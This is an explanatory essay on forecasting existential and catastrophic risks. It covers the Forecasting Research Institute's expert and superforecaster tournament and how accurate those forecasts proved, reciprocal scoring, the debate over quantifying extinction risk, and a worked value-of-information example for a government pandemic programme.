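From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely various disasters were. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a short period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these medians:

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
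|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

If the risk is the same every year, a 9 percent risk by 2100 is about 12 in 10,000 a year, and a 20 percent risk is about 29 in 10,000. Both are well above 4 in 10,000, the annual risk at which the government's programme breaks even. But both figures include the risk from nuclear war, AI and every other cause, so they can't replace a forecast for pandemics.

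The institute offered participants money for persuading others, but few changed their minds in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

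The tournament's format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that better discussions would fail too.

The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about these risks. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the evidence on each danger.

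The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the choice of format would affect the tournament's participants less, but the tournament didn't test this. A government that asks experts for a very small probability should ask in both forms and investigate any large difference.

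### What happened to the early predictions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. They gave these probabilities to what AI systems achieved:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
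| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the forecasters were not simply too cautious about new technology.

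In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. But some forecasters have overestimated it. When the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in AI 2027, its scenario of fast AI progress, it judged that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The group was grading its own predictions, but it had published them in advance.

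Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, though not enough to clearly beat extending the trend.

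### Why months say little about decades

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the most accurate quarter of participants did not clearly side with either the pessimists or the optimists.

One reason is that people can do well on short-term questions by expecting little to change. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, someone who always says that it won't happen is right in 99 years out of 100. Over 50 years, the chance that it happens at least once is 39 percent, so ruling it out would be a very bad forecast.

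The early questions may also test the wrong knowledge. The experts' probability for the Olympiad result was nearly four times the superforecasters', which is some evidence that the experts better understood how fast AI was improving. It is much weaker evidence about whether very capable AI would kill people, where the two groups disagreed more. Beard and colleagues add that superforecasters' advantage shrinks considerably on questions more than 12 months ahead, although nobody knows whether anyone else would do better.

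Researchers can instead look for short-term indicators, early events to which the two sides assign different probabilities. In the tournament, though, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. If one side gives an event a 50 percent chance and the other gives it 40 percent, seeing it happen multiplies the odds in favour of the first side by only 1.25. It would take 14 such events, all independent and all favouring the same side, to reach odds of 20 to 1. A few indicators on which the sides strongly disagree would be more useful. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, allowing a test over eight years.

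### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful forecasts when the outcome will be known too late or never. Forecasters with good records are divided into two separate groups, and each person is paid for forecasting close to the other group's median. Anyone who expects the other group to try to be accurate then has a reason to do the same.

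Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can go wrong if they all expect the others to be lazy. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. Someone who does no work says zero, someone who does a quick search says 100 million, and someone who does serious modelling says 500 million. They can win by agreeing on any of the three. But if the others know that one of them always does the serious modelling, only 500 million can win. This also requires everyone who does the modelling to reach the same answer, which experts on catastrophes often don't.

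Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. The second group was slightly worse than the first at giving ranges, but both clearly beat the lottery group.

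So rewarding people for matching good forecasters can be nearly as strong an incentive as rewarding them for matching reality, at least over four weeks. But the panel that the second group tried to match was competing for accuracy prizes. On a question about the next century, neither group would have that link to a real outcome.

Like other kinds of peer prediction, reciprocal scoring discourages people from reporting a danger that only they have noticed. The researchers propose using large teams to remedy this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, however, the chance that they all miss it is 61 percent. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better at getting people to use obscure evidence than at finding a factor that almost everyone has overlooked.

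These methods may be most useful for shorter periods. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that better forecasts for the next one to five years alone could save a very large number of lives. A government could use such forecasts to decide when to strengthen its defences, even if they are of little help in estimating the risk in 2100.

### The dispute over putting numbers on extinction

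In the review of methods by Beard and colleagues, no method was best. They rated ten methods on four qualities and found that each scored low on at least one. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a large existing model | High | High | Very low | High |
| Structured questioning of experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
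| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |

The ratings are informal judgements, and a badly adapted model would not deserve the ratings in the first row. Researchers often use the easiest methods. In the review, 45 percent of sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

Beard and colleagues recommend more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Good questioning can also expose a hidden assumption. When David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many disputed that it could happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and in the end only one still said it was, arguing that public health services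 would always respond well enough. A government can investigate that assumption more easily than a bare claim of impossibility.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event has to be to count as one. People comparing forecasts can easily overlook that one may refer to the collapse of civilisation and another to extinction. He also noticed that the methods Beard and colleagues rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, and argued that quantifying a risk is worth the effort only if the result could change a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no disadvantages, people should take it whatever the size of the risk.

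In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that better methods are usually harder to use, but thought researchers could easily make their current work both better and more convenient. For example, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are. The two sides differ mainly in emphasis. Baum's test suits the running example because the government's programme has a large cost, so the size of the risk matters.

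Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability needs support from past frequencies, a well-tested theory, or the judgement of people with a relevant forecasting record. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroid impacts. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no accepted theory, and a good record of forecasting elections or oil prices doesn't show skill at forecasting extinction. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

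Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who is regularly right about AI progress. She then worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Her argument is convincing for near-term questions, but forecasters' accuracy on those questions in the tournament showed no link to their beliefs about extinction, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

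Aryeh Englander's stronger objection is that if the estimates are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make matters worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger adds that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. If the government in the running example rejects the programme to save money, it is acting as though the risk were below 4 in 10,000.

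Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat a median of 6 or 1 percent as a measurement. But a decision made without numbers still depends on a judgement of probability, and that judgement is harder for others to criticise. A reasonable compromise is to work out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision, then ask whether the evidence can show if it is above or below that level.

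### The government's decision

The programme costs $20 billion a year and halves the chance of losing $100 trillion. If the annual probability is *p*, its expected net benefit in billions of dollars a year is

½ × *p* × 100,000 − 20

If *u* is the chance that the model is unsound, and the risk in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the corrected probability is

*p* = 0.0001(1 − *u*) + 0.001*u* = 0.0001 + 0.0009*u*

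This probability exceeds the break-even point of 4 in 10,000 when *u* is more than one third. At the government's assumed *u* of 10 percent, the probability is 1.9 in 10,000. The programme then prevents an expected loss of $9.5 billion a year but costs $20 billion, so on these figures the government shouldn't buy it.

### What better evidence would be worth

Suppose an experiment could show for certain whether the model is sound. There is a 90 percent chance that it is, in which case the government would still not buy the programme. But there is a 10 percent chance of learning that the risk is 1 in 1,000. The programme would then prevent an expected loss of $50 billion a year for $20 billion, a net gain of $30 billion. A 10 percent chance of gaining $30 billion is worth $3 billion, so the government should be willing to pay up to that amount for each year it could use the answer.

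This is the value of information, which is the difference between the expected result of deciding with the evidence and of deciding without it. It depends on how close the decision already is:

| Chance that the model is unsound | Net benefit of buying the programme now, $ billion a year | Value of finding out, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −14.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 percent | −10.5 | 3 |
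| One third | 0 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 90 percent | 25.5 | 1.5 |

The evidence is worth most when the chance is one third, because without it the government would have no reason to prefer either choice. It is worth little when the government is already almost sure what to do.

A real experiment would be less conclusive. Suppose the modellers try to predict a past pandemic not used for calibration, and that an unsound model fails this test 80 percent of the time and a sound one 10 percent. A failure would raise the chance that the model is unsound from 10 to 47 percent, so the government would buy the programme. It would have an 8 percent chance of buying it when the model is unsound, gaining $30 billion a year, and a 9 percent chance of buying it when the model is sound, losing $15 billion a year. The test is therefore worth about $1.05 billion a year, roughly a third of the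 value of certainty.

If a sound model failed the test 20 percent of the time, a failure would raise the chance that the model is unsound to only 31 percent. That is still below one third, so the government wouldn't buy the programme whatever the result. The test would be worth nothing for this decision, though the modellers would learn something from it.

The $3 billion figure also depends on the guess that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the model is unsound. If that risk is instead 1 in 300, the corrected probability is 4.2 in 10,000 and the government should buy the programme now. Finding out whether the model is sound would then be worth $13.5 billion a year, because there would be a 90 percent chance of learning that it is, and the government would then avoid a net loss of $15 billion by not buying. A survey of historical pandemics that narrowed this guess might be a better investment than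 another test of the model.

### Four ways to decide

Expected value, the rule used so far, multiplies each possible gain or loss by its probability and adds the results. It suits decisions where the probabilities have some support and the losses are limited, especially if a government makes many such decisions and can absorb the occasional mistake. It works badly when the stakes are enormous. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even a tiny reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe could plausibly have a very high expected value. If the loss were 10,000 times larger than in the running example, the programme would break even at a risk of 4 in 100 million. No simulation can distinguish such a risk from zero, so the decision would depend almost entirely on a guess about unknown flaws in the model.

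Robust decision making looks for a policy that does reasonably well across many possible futures. Analysts run the model with a wide range of assumptions, find out when each policy fails, and then try to improve the policies. One way to compare them is by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. Suppose the government could also buy a smaller programme that costs $5 billion a year and cuts the risk by a quarter:

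| Policy | Net benefit if the risk is 1 in 10,000, $ billion a year | Net benefit if it is 1 in 1,000, $ billion a year | Largest regret, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Smaller programme | −2.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Full programme | −15 | 30 | 15 |

The smaller programme has the lowest maximum regret. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is unsound, the programme's expected net cost is $0.25 billion a year, a low price for protection against a serious mistake. Minimising maximum regret suits governments that can't agree on probabilities and have flexible options. But the result depends on which futures the analysts include. Adding one in which the risk is 1 in 100 raises the smaller programme's maximum regret to $235 billion and makes the full programme the better choice.

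Precaution means acting against a grave danger without waiting for proof. Its strictest version chooses the policy with the best worst case, however unlikely that case is. This rule is most reasonable when the harm would be irreversible and avoiding it would require giving up little. Not building mirror-image bacteria is a good example. The rule is less helpful when every option has a terrible worst case. The $20 billion might otherwise pay for hospitals or protection against another catastrophe. Precautions can also increase a risk, as Englander points out about AI restrictions.

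A government can set triggers, deciding in advance which observation will lead to which action. In the running example, it could commit to buying the programme if the model fails the past-pandemic test with the 80 and 10 percent failure rates. This commitment makes it harder for modellers to explain away a failure, or for ministers to ignore it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends triggers for AI policy, suggesting that governments reconsider their plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research.

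A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. A government can expand retraining after job losses begin, but a pandemic programme that takes three years to build has to start before the pandemic does. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with AI, since some credible forecasters expect systems that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. They also recommend planning for several futures without first agreeing on their probabilities, as defence planners do.

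The government can combine some of these rules. It could buy the smaller programme now, pay for the past-pandemic test, and commit to the full programme if the model fails that test. This plan would be wrong if the smaller programme turned out to be useless, so the government should check the programme's assumed effect as carefully as it checks the risk.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can make these calculations only if the modellers tell them more than one probability. Beard and colleagues praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for describing how likely an outcome is separately from how confident its scientists are in that judgement. A report of a simulated forecast should disclose:

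1. **The event:** how severe it must be to count, over what period, and which policies the forecast assumes.
2. **The evidence:** which data the modellers used for calibration, which they kept for out-of-sample tests, and which tests the model failed.
3. **The omissions:** which causes and responses the model leaves out, and whether each would probably raise or lower the risk.
4. **The correction:** the simulated probability, the chance that the model is unsound, and the risk assumed in that case, as three separate numbers.
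5. **The uncertainty:** how much comes from the limited number of runs and how much from the assumptions.
6. **The decision:** the probability at which the best choice changes, and the assumptions that could move the forecast past it.
7. **The reaction:** the risk with and without the proposed action, and any effect that publishing the forecast may have.
8. **The forecasters:** who made and paid for the forecast, what they stand to gain, their record on similar questions, and any AI systems they used.
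9. **The next review:** the date, and the observations that would make the modellers revise the forecast sooner.
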